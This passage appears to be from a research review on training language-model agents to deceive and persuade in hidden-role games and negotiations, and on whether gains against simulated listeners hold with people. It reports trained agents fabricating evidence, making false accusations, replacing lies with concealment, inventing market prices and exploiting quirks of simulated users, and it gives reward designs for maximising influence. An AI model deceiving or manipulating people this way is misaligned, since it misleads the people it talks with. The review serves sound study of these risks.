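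Crewmates trained with both parts won twice as often as those trained only on the game's own rewards, which were mainly for winning and completing tasks. Most of the improvement came from listening, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. The crewmates already shared their suspicions without it.

When Sarkar and colleagues had all the crewmates learn together, the crewmates sometimes learned to say nothing, so that only the imposter spoke and everyone voted for the speaker. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail against an imposter who knew the trick. The researchers prevented it by keeping one crewmate fixed, so that the others had to communicate with a player who didn't share their habits.

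The crewmates were rewarded for leading others to true beliefs about who the imposter was, but not for doing so honestly. After training, they often made up evidence to get the real imposter voted out. Imposters trained with the opposite reward learned to talk like the crewmates and accuse someone else, and the crewmates sometimes believed them.

*The Stackelberg Speaker* rewards a message for its likely effect on the next player's reply. The name comes from an economic model in which a leader moves first, anticipating how a follower will respond. Before speaking, a language model writes three desirable replies from the next player and three undesirable ones. For a werewolf, a desirable reply might be "I suspect Player 4 too" and an undesirable one "Player 2 is avoiding the question". The model then drafts a message, and a smaller model, the Refiner, rewrites it. The Refiner also helped a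 buyer haggle over Amazon products.

During training, the Refiner produces eight versions of each message. Another model, which stays fixed, estimates how likely the next player would be to give each of the six replies after reading version *u*. The reward is

*R*(*u*) = Σ log *P*(wanted reply | *u*) − Σ log *P*(unwanted reply | *u*)

Doubling the probability of one wanted reply or halving the probability of an unwanted one therefore adds log 2 (about 0.69). GRPO then compares the eight versions.

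The researchers added the Refiner to two existing agents in each of three games: Werewolf, Avalon and One Night Ultimate Werewolf. Over 500 games of each kind among mixed groups of agents, win rates rose in all six cases, by 2 to 8 percentage points. In Werewolf, the better agent's win rate rose from 38.6% to 44.7%. These gains are much smaller than those from training a whole side, but they are better evidence of influence because the Refiner changes only what the agent says. The underlying agent still chooses the votes and night actions.

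The Refiner can change a message's content as well as its style, and content probably matters more to other models. Li and colleagues replayed games with one player's messages either unaltered or reworded to be simpler, richer, blunter or more polite, while trying to keep the content the same. Across 4,335 replays, rewording did not change how much the other models trusted the speaker. Its largest apparent effect on votes was about 4 points, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The Refiner's gains may therefore come from better accusations and added detail, and its messages did get longer with training.

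### Would the same messages move people?

A message that changes a model's vote may not change a person's, because models can be unusually easy to influence. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025), good players in Avalon did worse with a 405-billion-parameter model than with a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model tended to comply when evil players made requests such as "I should be in the party." A speaker trained against such listeners might learn simply to ask. People can also respond to things models ignore. Tone made no clear difference in Li and colleagues' replays, but it changed the prices people offered in Jeong and colleagues' bargaining experiments.

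Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that success against other models does not establish success with people, and that their trained agents might be winning votes with evidence, repetition, confidence or tricks that work only on particular models. Rankings of models don't resolve either uncertainty. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* includes a Werewolf leaderboard, but ratings of models against each other can't be compared with human ability, as *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out about a similar benchmark.

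In a small test of the Refiner, 16 volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six agents. The Refiner reduced the votes that people cast against one agent from 1.58 to 1.08 per game, and against a stronger agent from 0.54 to 0.39. Both agents also won more often. This suggests that better messages made people less suspicious, but the study did not measure whether people voted for the players the agents accused.

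The vote counts are also hard to believe. If each kind of agent appeared equally often, they imply that each person cast about 5.5 votes per game against the agents, while a seven-player game would usually end after two or three votes. *CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, has a similar problem. Its printed averages for five-player games imply about 1.6 votes per person per game, but the paper gives the maximum as one. The study trained an agent to identify roles and cite the evidence for its conclusions, with no reward for influence. By the printed averages, people voted against this agent less than any other, which would suggest, if the counts were right, that reading other players can be enough to make an agent seem trustworthy.

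A better test, which none of these studies ran, would use the team-approval design with people. Each person would vote privately on a proposed team, read a message from either the trained or the untrained model, and vote again. If the trained model's messages moved more votes in the intended direction, that would show training had made it better at influencing people, at least in that game.

The clearest success against people came mainly from inferring other players' roles. Rahimirad and colleagues' agent, GRAIL, estimates each player's role with a probability calculation and uses a language model only to interpret the conversation and write messages. In each Avalon game, three copies of GRAIL and one person played the good side against two people on the evil side. The participants did not know that any players were machines. GRAIL's side won 67% of 15 games, compared with 27% for a side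 using OpenAI's o4-mini, a difference just short of statistical significance. GRAIL was also better than people at judging whether a proposed team contained an evil player. People rated its comments as more helpful than those of human teammates, but the researchers write that it "often fails to convey reasoning persuasively".

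## Do skills learned in one game carry over to other games and to ordinary dialogue?

Zhang and colleagues found that training on hidden-role games can make a model better at reading other players and swaying their votes, but they tested the model only on the kinds of games it had practised. A model that wins more often at Werewolf may have learned something general about how groups make decisions, or just the habits of one opponent. Only the general knowledge would help in a different game or a sales call.

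### Three new games

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (November 2026), Keyu He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three hidden-role games (Werewolves, Undercover and Insider) and tested it on three others (Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon). The games come from *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 games for language models. In all six, a larger team tries to identify one or two hidden opponents by talking and voting. In Chameleon, for example, four players know a secret word and a fifth, the Chameleon, doesn't. Each player gives a one-word clue, and after a discussion they vote on who is bluffing. A Chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the word.

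The model was first trained to imitate turns from 292 games that stronger models had won. It was then trained with GRPO, with a reward for winning and a penalty for malformed replies. During GRPO, the model played one seat, and frozen copies of the imitation-stage model played its teammates. A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the other team. In the tests, the trained model controlled a whole team against Gemma.

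| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wins on the trained games | Wins on the held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with strategy advice written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Main run, 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Main run, 240 steps | 85.6% | 44.7% |
| Rerun, 180 steps | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Average of ten lighter runs, 240 steps | 75.0% | 45.8% |

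Imitation helped only on the trained games. Reinforcement learning also raised the main run's win rate on the held-out games, from about 40% to 54%, but that figure overstates the gain because the researchers report the run at the point where it did best on those games. After 60 more steps, the win rate fell to 45%. The rerun, with the same training recipe, reached 51% on the held-out games after 60 steps but fell to 38% by step 180, no better than the untrained model.

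The ten lighter runs, which used half as many games per step, are a fairer guide because the researchers tested them at fixed points. All ten ended above the imitation-stage model on the held-out games, but the average gain was six percentage points, compared with 18 on the trained games. So some skill carries over, but much less than the headline result suggests. The pattern was the same for other model sizes. With reinforcement learning, a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained 32 points on the trained games and 4 on the held-out ones, and a model with 32 billion parameters gained 21 and 7.

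The researchers also rated the models on 17 SocialGym games of all kinds. Ratings rose for models of every size, mostly because of the hidden-role games, though the smallest and largest models also improved at a bargaining game. Ratings did not change significantly in the "social strategy" games, such as Survivor, where players build alliances openly and a jury votes for the winner. Those games are arguably the closest in the collection to ordinary persuasion, but their ratings are among the least reliable, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

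### Finding a hidden player and being one

The gains also depended on which side the model played. The researchers tested it against Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B, the latter of which it had never faced in training. The win rates below cover all six games.

| Role and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 steps of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden player, against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
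| Finding the hidden player, against Qwen3.8 | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hiding, against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hiding, against Qwen3.8 | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the model about 16 points better at finding hidden players, whichever opponent it faced. As a hidden player, it improved by 22 points against Gemma but did not improve against Qwen3.8. Performance also depended on the opponent for the bargaining models that did best against opponents from a familiar family.

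The difference may come from whom the model had to influence. When it was looking for hidden players, most of the voters were copies of itself. Reinforcement learning taught these copies to share what they knew and vote together. In Werewolves, the Seer can secretly check one player each night. After training, it announced the results 63% of the time, up from 35%, and the share of rounds in which the villagers voted unanimously rose from 35% to 64%. In one game, three villagers repeated the Seer's speech almost word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself in the third person when she warned that two players were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted". The villagers voted out a werewolf and won.

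A hidden player, however, has to fool players controlled by another model. In that role, the trained model accused players it knew to be innocent in 34% of its speeches, up from 22% after imitation, and stated known falsehoods less often (8%, down from 13%). False accusations are harder to refute than false statements about the game, but the new tactics evidently worked on Gemma and not on Qwen3.8.

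The model probably also got better at reading other players. On the held-out games, the share of its votes that went to a hidden player rose from 47% to 64%. A team of copies of the model can't produce that increase by agreeing on a random suspect.

Most of the decline after step 180 was in the hidden roles of the held-out games. Resistance spies, who win by sabotaging missions, sabotaged less consistently and won 27 of their 60 games, down from 52. Chameleons who were caught guessed the secret word 37% of the time, down from 92%. One said it needed to eat some cheese and then guessed "moo", the clue it had given earlier.

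### One seat, one team or both teams

In the main run, the model trained as one player alongside fixed teammates. Keyu He and colleagues also had it control a whole team against Gemma, and play both teams in self-play. All three methods reached about 68% on the trained games within 60 steps. In self-play, the model never trained against Gemma, so it didn't need to practise against a particular opponent to start beating it.

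The self-play model won 43% of the held-out games after 40 training steps, but near step 90 its messages began running to the length limit, and restarting the training didn't help. All twelve single-seat runs finished without this problem.

Whole-team training reached 80% on the trained games and about 47% on the held-out ones. The researchers conclude that single-seat training generalises better, because its best checkpoint reached 54%. But 47% is slightly higher than the average of the ten lighter single-seat runs and well above the final result of the single-seat rerun, so single-seat training's apparent advantage may be luck.

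### Does deception in games spread to other conversations?

The study's one test outside games used *AI-LieDar* (2024), a set of 60 scenarios in which telling the truth conflicts with a model's goal. For example, a salesperson might have to decide whether to mention a faulty zipper. A language model, GPT-6-Luna, played the human in each conversation and judged whether the trained model had told the truth, concealed or dodged it (a "partial lie"), or stated something false. Each version of the trained model had about 290 conversations.

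| Version of Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Concealed or equivocated | Stated a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Between the imitation stage and step 240, falsification fell from 47% to 31% of conversations, while concealment and equivocation rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations hardly changed, so reinforcement learning on games seems to have replaced lies with evasions rather than made the model more honest. The hidden players changed similarly, making fewer false statements and more accusations that nobody could disprove.

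Hiding a fault can mislead a customer as effectively as denying it, and may be harder for the customer to prove afterwards. A safety test that counted only false statements would have shown the model improving. But the results don't show that the model became better at manipulating anyone, because the judge classified only what the model said. No one measured whether the other side formed a false belief or bought the faulty product, and a clumsy evasion might have made a customer suspicious instead.

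It's also uncertain whether practice at deception caused the change. The imitation stage alone had made replies about half as long and cut falsification from 62% to 47%. After reinforcement learning, the model took no action on about 4% of its turns, which a judge might sometimes have counted as evasion. A comparison model trained on an unrelated task would help separate these explanations, but the study has none. The scenarios also give the model a motive to deceive, and in the original *AI-LieDar* experiments, removing such motives raised the rate of truthfulness by about 40%.

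### Six kinds of negotiation

A skill might carry over more easily between tasks that resemble each other. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a method they call SocialRL to train a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each of six tasks, then tested every copy on all six. CaSiNo is like Deal or No Deal, except that the players divide camping supplies. Craigslist and Marketplace are price negotiations. In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter agree on five terms of a contract, and in Calendar, two sides with different preferences pick a meeting time. Scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on how good the agreement is for the model's side.

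The six specialists averaged 0.619 on their own tasks, compared with 0.389 for the untrained model. The much larger GPT-5.1 also averaged 0.619, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.708. The next table shows how training on each task changed the score on every task. Bold figures mark the task the model trained on.

| Trained on | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace | Average change on the other five |
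|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained score) | 0.583 | 0.476 | 0.318 | 0.479 | 0.301 | 0.174 | |
| Deal or No Deal | **+0.073** | +0.015 | −0.036 | +0.002 | +0.069 | −0.024 | +0.005 |
| CaSiNo | +0.014 | **+0.027** | −0.009 | −0.016 | +0.030 | −0.006 | +0.003 |
| Craigslist | −0.019 | +0.018 | **+0.265** | −0.032 | −0.035 | +0.317 | +0.050 |
| Job Interview | +0.027 | +0.035 | +0.010 | **+0.115** | +0.072 | −0.013 | +0.026 |
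| Calendar | +0.024 | −0.002 | −0.151 | −0.168 | **+0.239** | −0.002 | −0.060 |
| Marketplace | −0.025 | −0.012 | +0.184 | −0.108 | −0.033 | **+0.664** | +0.001 |

By far the largest gains on an unpractised task came from training on one price negotiation and testing on the other. Craigslist training raised the Marketplace score by 0.317, and Marketplace training raised the Craigslist score by 0.184. The smallest effects, changes of 0.002, included those of Deal or No Deal training on Job Interview and of Calendar training on CaSiNo and Marketplace. Of the 30 effects on other tasks, 17 were negative. The largest drops came from Calendar training, which lowered the Job Interview score by 0.168 and the Craigslist score by 0.151.

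Hua and colleagues conclude that skills transfer between tasks whose interactions have a similar structure. The price negotiations support this, with large gains between Craigslist and Marketplace, but the two item-dividing games helped each other by only about 0.015, which could easily be noise. Without the two Craigslist–Marketplace effects, the average effect on an unpractised task is slightly negative, at −0.013. Training on Job Interview helped most broadly, with small gains on four of the other five tasks, perhaps because its contracts combine several kinds of issue.

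The same simple habits also help in both price negotiations. After training, the Craigslist buyer opened below its own target price in 78% of negotiations, up from 3%. In Marketplace, the buyer's average opening offer fell from 96% of its limit to 36%, and it stopped revealing its limit or budget, which it had done in 62% of its opening messages. However, Craigslist training brought no gain in Job Interview or Calendar.

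Most of the largest gain probably came from imitation. Unlike the other four specialists, the Craigslist and Marketplace models imitated example negotiations before reinforcement learning, because the untrained buyer rarely opened with a low offer and so had little chance to learn that it helped. A model that had only imitated Craigslist bargaining already scored 0.444 on Marketplace, close to the fully trained Craigslist model's 0.491. In the SocialGym study, however, imitation brought no clear gain on new games. Imitation also taught the Craigslist buyer to cite market prices, which it did in 30% of its messages, up from 4%. The task gave it no information about market prices, and it made up some of these claims.

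A single model can learn all six tasks if it trains on them one after another. It averaged 0.627 when the researchers chose the order using the results in the table, and 0.562 when they deliberately chose a bad order. But this model practised every task, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do on a seventh.

Written advice can also be specific to one game. In an experiment for *SocialGym*, He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play ten games against itself and write a strategy guide from the results. A guide based on the game being tested raised the model's rating by 51 points on average, mainly because it won more often as a werewolf. Guides based on other hidden-role games lowered its rating by 13 points, which could have been chance.

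### Can a model learn to read minds in general?

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe and want. If a model could learn it as a general skill, training in one game might help it in any conversation. Sarangi and Salam (2026) tested this in *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* by training a small model on theory-of-mind questions with known answers. They found that the gains did not carry over to tests with a different structure. Occasional improvements on unfamiliar tests came and went unpredictably during training, much like the held-out wins in the SocialGym rerun.

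An earlier version of their paper, *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025), gives detailed results for a model with 7 billion parameters. One set of questions is about conversations that people join and leave, so some miss what others say. Training raised the model's accuracy on questions about a character's false beliefs from 27% to 92%. The trained model scored 41% when listing which characters in the same conversations knew a fact or could answer a question, compared with 43% before training. On a separate test, OpenToM, every trained version scored between 57% and 62%, while the untrained model scored 59%.

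Another set of questions nests beliefs, as in "Anne thinks that Bob thinks that the apple is in the box". The untrained model got 66% right with one level of belief and 34% with four. After training on up to three levels, it got 73% right with one level and 94% with four. Four levels should be harder than one, so the model had probably learned a pattern in the stories, which all follow a template. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports that such shortcuts can produce up to 99% accuracy on some theory-of-mind tasks.

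Practice at predicting people may still help a model on the task it practised. Hua and colleagues trained models on negotiations in which GPT-5.2 wrote down what the other side wanted, made its move and then predicted the response. Across four of their tasks, these models averaged 0.546, compared with 0.500 for models that had imitated only the moves. Instructing the untrained model to reason this way lowered its score from 0.454 to 0.353. Better predictions of the other side's next action were associated with better deals, but better guesses about its preferences were not. The trained models were tested on the tasks they had practised, so their gains don't contradict Sarangi and Salam's results.

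### Do models that win games also persuade?

A model's game results could still predict how persuasive it is, even if training on games teaches few general skills. No published study seems to have tested this by comparing models' rankings in games with their measured ability to persuade people, or even with their scores on automated persuasion tests.

Some studies come close to testing whether success in a game predicts persuasion elsewhere. He et al. compared ten models' SocialGym ratings with their results on tests of knowledge, theory of mind and privacy, but not with tests of persuasion. *Among Them* (2025) had eight models play a game inspired by Among Us and found that they used 22 of 25 persuasion techniques and that larger models had no advantage. It treats success in the game as a measure of persuasion, so it can't show whether that success predicts persuasion in other settings.

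A model's ranking also depends heavily on the game. In SocialGym, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came last overall but first in three games, including Sheriff, where players smuggle goods past an inspector and offer bribes. It did well in Sheriff largely because it inspected most bags that came with a bribe, while stronger models often took the money. In Resistance, GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten models at opposing the spies but only average as a spy.

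Different persuasion tests also rank the same models differently. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated tests on the same 15 models. They left out hidden-role games because a model's result depends on the models it plays with. The average correlation between the rankings from the eight reliable tests was only 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Among the five most advanced models, it was zero. They also cite a study by Zaman and colleagues that found an average correlation of 0.055 between the rankings of six models in different manipulation tests.

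Part of the disagreement comes from willingness rather than ability. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models in four of the five tests of rational persuasion and among the bottom two in all three reliable tests of manipulation, where it often declined the task. In a test that asked models to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its answers. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. If models are more willing to deceive in a game than elsewhere, game results might reveal an ability that some persuasion tests miss, but they would poorly predict how a model responds when asked to manipulate a person.

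General ability could also produce a misleading correlation between game skill and persuasion. If two scores are related only through a third, their correlation should be roughly the product of their correlations with it. SocialGym's hidden-role ratings have a correlation of 0.81 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. In Dementaviciute and colleagues' study, MMLU-Pro had a correlation of 0.91 with a test of changing a listener's opinion and −0.52 with a test of arguing for false claims. Even if hidden-role games measured nothing specific to persuasion, their ratings could have a correlation of about 0.74 with the first persuasion test and −0.42 with the second. The two studies used different models, so these figures are only illustrative. Measuring the link directly would require many models, because with 15 the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.27.

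The listener also makes it harder to predict whether skills will carry over. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed language models to influence other models by persuasion, deception or coercion, in settings from reviewing documents to scheduling meetings. Deception had the largest effects overall. The models' success at persuasion varied so much between settings that no clear ranking emerged.

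The scheduling experiment shows how much the listener can matter. Each persuader earned 1 point for getting its preferred meeting time, 0.5 for an acceptable alternative, and nothing for a bad time or no agreement. Instructions to persuade raised the share of negotiations that ended at the preferred time from 3% to 36%, but 35% ended with no meeting, so the average score hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pressure by offering a compromise, which the persuader then refused. Persuasion lowered the score in five of the six pairings with Claude as the listener and raised it in seven of the 12 pairings with two other models. Testing only one of these listeners could therefore have made the same tactics look either useful or self-defeating.

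*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* compares OpenAI's o3 with human persuaders. In a tightly controlled persuasion game, o3 did worse than human players when it had to work out the target's hidden state of mind. In two more realistic experiments with real people as listeners, it was at least as persuasive as humans, while appealing less often to what the listeners knew or wanted. Results from one model can't establish a correlation, but anyone who judged o3 by the controlled game would have underestimated its ability to persuade people.

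## Do gains against simulated people hold with real people?

Researchers usually train and test persuasive programs on simulated listeners. The rules of Go determine exactly what each move does, but a simulated listener is only a guess at how a person would respond. A planner searches for whatever persuades the simulated listener, which can include tactics that would work on no real person.

### How a better planner can do worse

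Suppose a program can use either of two tactics. With a simulated listener, tactic A succeeds 70% of the time and tactic B 60%. With people, A succeeds 40% of the time and B 55%. The program tries each tactic in some simulated conversations, then uses the one that succeeded more often, choosing at random if they tie.

| Simulated conversations per tactic | How often the program picks A | Success with simulated listeners | Success with people |
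|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 66% | 47% |
| 10 | 68% | 67% | 45% |
| 100 | 93% | 69% | 41% |

With more simulation, the program scores higher in its own tests but does worse with real people. Choosing at random would have persuaded 47.5% of people, more than any version in the table.

The program chose wrongly because the simulator ranked the tactics in the wrong order. If the simulator had put A at 70% and B at 85%, its total error would have been larger, but the program would have chosen correctly. So a simulator can match people's average behaviour and still mislead a planner, if its behaviour doesn't change as people's does when the program says something different. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) tests this in ordinary chats by comparing users' replies after an assistant challenges their position with their replies after it endorses it. One GPT simulator's rate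 of pushback changed far less between the two cases than real users' did. A second GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer.

Programs do learn to exploit such errors. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an agent trained with a simulated user whose replies varied very little. The agent kept earning high rewards in training while its score on a separate benchmark fell. It had apparently found phrasings that reliably drew favourable answers from that one simulator.

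### Customers who never walk away

Simulated people tend to be too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds that when GPT-4o played a customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of real people's. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of real people's.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 chats between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for a match for their adult children, and 793 of them paid. At several points in a sample of these chats, Chen gave a simulated parent the real conversation so far and asked for the next message. A language model then labelled the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying.

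| What the sales agent had just done | Weighing a purchase (real, simulated) | Resisting (real, simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a neutral question | 3.5%, 4.7% | 10.6%, 2.4% |
| Made a sales pitch | 45.3%, 75.2% | 11.8%, 5.6% |
| Pushed to close the sale | 41.4%, 52.1% | 18.9%, 10.7% |
| Answered an objection | 26.6%, 43.6% | 31.9%, 29.8% |

Pitching therefore looked much more effective in the simulator than it was with real people, while neutral questions aroused about as little interest in both. An error like this could lead a planner to choose the wrong tactic.

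Nearly all of the simulator's error concerned people who never bought. Real non-buyers resisted in 25% of their messages and simulated ones in 13.5%. Where one parent had written "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. Chen then instructed the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This corrected the average level of resistance but made eventual buyers too resistant, because the simulator couldn't identify which people were losing interest.

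However, simulated non-buyers were on the verge of paying 4.3% of the time, the same rate as real ones. A program rewarded only for completed sales might therefore be misled less than one rewarded at each turn for signs of interest. But Chen simulated one message at a time, so it's unknown how many of the extra interested parents would have paid by the end of a full simulated conversation. Chen also didn't train a sales agent on the simulator, so the harm to a trained agent is a prediction.

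### Do simulated beliefs change as people's do?

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* tracks the beliefs of 255 online participants as each talks with GPT-5. Participants first rated their agreement with a statement, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the other side, and in most of the study participants rated the statement again after each of its messages. The researchers sorted 84 participants into two groups. About half hardly changed their ratings, ending 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. The others changed their ratings a lot early on, then moved part of the way back, ending 44 points closer.

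The researchers also built a simulated listener that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs. It links the statement to a few related beliefs, such as whether short videos reduce people's attention span, and gives each a probability. A language model splits the persuader's message into separate claims, the program raises or lowers the probabilities to match, and the model then writes a reply that fits them.

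In a test against real participants who had started with similar beliefs, the simulator's final beliefs were off by an average of 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two plain language-model listeners had errors of about 0.145, and using one participant's final beliefs to predict those of another who had started with similar beliefs gave an error of 0.151. All three simulators therefore predicted a person about as well as another person did, but people who started out alike ended up so far apart that this test can barely distinguish a good simulator from a poor one.

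A cruder test clearly separated the plain simulated listeners from the belief-tracking one. It used a persuader that only repeated that the statement was true, or false. Among six persuaders, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the repeater ranked second with one plain listener and first with the other, but last with the belief-tracking listener. A planner that practised on the plain listeners could learn that repetition works better than argument. The researchers didn't test the repeater on people, but it's hard to believe it would outdo most of the leading models.

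Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, instead gave language models equations for how people update their beliefs. One of these, Grether's α-β model, can be written as

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a court puts the odds of guilt at 1 to 4 and hears evidence of strength 4. If α and β are both 1, the court reasons perfectly and reaches even odds, or 50%. With β = 0.5 it underreacts to the evidence and reaches only 33%. With α = 0.5 it gives too little weight to its earlier view and reaches 67%.

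Cheng and colleagues measured the fit on 56,623 cases from 446 sessions of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They estimated α and β for each session from its verdicts, then told language models to follow the equation with those values. The stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7–9.1% better than when given a persona description. Some of that gain may come from fitting α and β to the verdicts rather than from a better account of how courts reasoned.

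Two other studies suggest that plain language models are bad at judging which arguments convince people, the judgment that planning depends on most. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had 391 people in Britain read Reddit comments on three topics, and had six models simulate each person. The simulated people changed their opinions more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts, and the models failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. When the models were given a person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias in the final one. None gave realistic results when they had to generate the starting opinion themselves, as a simulated listener often must. Adding details of the person's background and personality didn't consistently help.

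*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used data from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. Eight models judged equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful replies, and each got 41–46% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, while people preferred replies that added something new. Part of the disagreement may be noise, since a poster may never have read some of the unmarked replies.

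### Programs that went on to meet people

Gains against simulated partners have often shrunk or disappeared in tests with people. This happened to the program trained on enlarged charity data and to the Craigslist dialogue manager trained with reinforcement learning. GDP-Zero's human test was small and its results were only partly favourable, and the human test by Hadoux and colleagues showed no clear benefit from search.

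*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the same persuaders on simulated and real people. In its scenario, an operator has to persuade a resident to leave a town as a wildfire approaches. DiPS has several operator personas, each with a different style of persuasion, such as empathetic or directive. At each turn, a value function estimates from the resident's recent messages how likely each persona is to lead to an evacuation. The program picks the persona with the highest estimate, and a language model writes a message in that style, using examples from past dialogues. The value function was trained by offline reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the resident agreed to leave.

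| Operator | Simulated residents | People playing residents | Rebuilt simulated residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiPS | 63% | 79% | 92% |
| Plain language model | 81% | 74% | 88% |
| Language model with examples from past dialogues | 78% | 68% | 78% |

DiPS came last with the simulated residents but first with people, so anyone who had relied on the simulation would have dropped it. But the reversal could be due to chance. The percentages for people are averages over nine characters. Counted by conversation, DiPS succeeded in 44 of 54, the plain model in 42 and the third operator in 35. The simulated results are based on only 27 conversations per operator. The participants were also acting and faced no real fire.

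Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt the simulated residents to be more like the human players. For example, a van driver stranded with elderly passengers now refused to leave without a definite transport plan. The researchers also improved DiPS's instructions. DiPS came first with the rebuilt residents, but nobody tested its new version on people. The researchers made both changes after seeing the human results, so the new agreement with those results is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate.

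A larger and cleaner experiment tested help with writing, not persuasion. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same assistant and varied only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person, and another had learned from real people's messages to chatbots. Then 283 people compared two assistants' replies side by side over at least five turns.

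The assistant trained with the role-playing model improved from 68.5 to 88.5 points out of 100 when tested with that same simulated user. Real people preferred it to the untrained assistant 51% of the time, which is no gain. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user 58% of the time.

Some skills carry over to real people. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes an agent that searches for objects and asks its user for clarification. It completed 29 of 50 tasks with a simulated user and 27 with a real person. The real person's answers averaged four words, compared with 30 for the simulated user. But the agent's user wanted it to succeed, which may not be true of someone a system is trying to persuade.

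An artificial listener can also make a persuader look weaker than it is. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, the persuader reveals facts about three policy proposals to get a listener to choose a particular one. When the listener's knowledge and values were hidden from the persuader, OpenAI's o3 succeeded 6% of the time with a scripted, perfectly rational bot and 51% of the time with people in the same role. Human persuaders succeeded 29% of the time with the bot and 34% with people. The bot responded only to relevant facts and never volunteered information, while people may be more forthcoming and can be swayed by rhetoric.

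Few studies compare results with simulated people to results with real people, and a study that reports a "human evaluation" may not do so. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), for example, GPT-4o plays the person being persuaded, and human annotators choose which of two finished dialogues they prefer.

### What reduces the error?

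Training simulators on human data has the best support, because Suh and colleagues showed that people preferred an assistant trained with such a simulator. Making that simulator larger also improved the assistant on an automated benchmark, while using larger role-playing models brought no clear gain. Simulators trained on human data also seem to be a harder test for assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did about 17% worse at its tasks with a simulator trained on real users' messages than with prompted ones.

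Varying the simulated listeners also seems to help, though the evidence comes from automated tests. In *LOGIGEN*, making the simulated user's replies more random prevented the fall in the agent's benchmark score. Cheng and colleagues trained persuaders on listeners that followed several equations. These persuaders shifted beliefs 2.5–12% more than ones trained only on perfectly rational listeners, even when GPT-5-mini was the listener. In Suh and colleagues' benchmark, giving the role-playing user varied personas and realistic opening messages raised the assistant's win rate over its untrained version from 55% to 61%. The simulator trained on human data raised it to 68%.

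Researchers can also test a program on listener models that were not used to train it. In Suh and colleagues' study, this exposed the problem before any person was involved. With a simulator built from a separate set of human conversations, the assistant trained on role-play scored 73 and the one trained on human data scored 83. Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on PROBE-RPO.

Both remedies work only if the listeners make different mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' Reddit study, the models agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with people. A tactic that works on five language models may therefore exploit something all five share.

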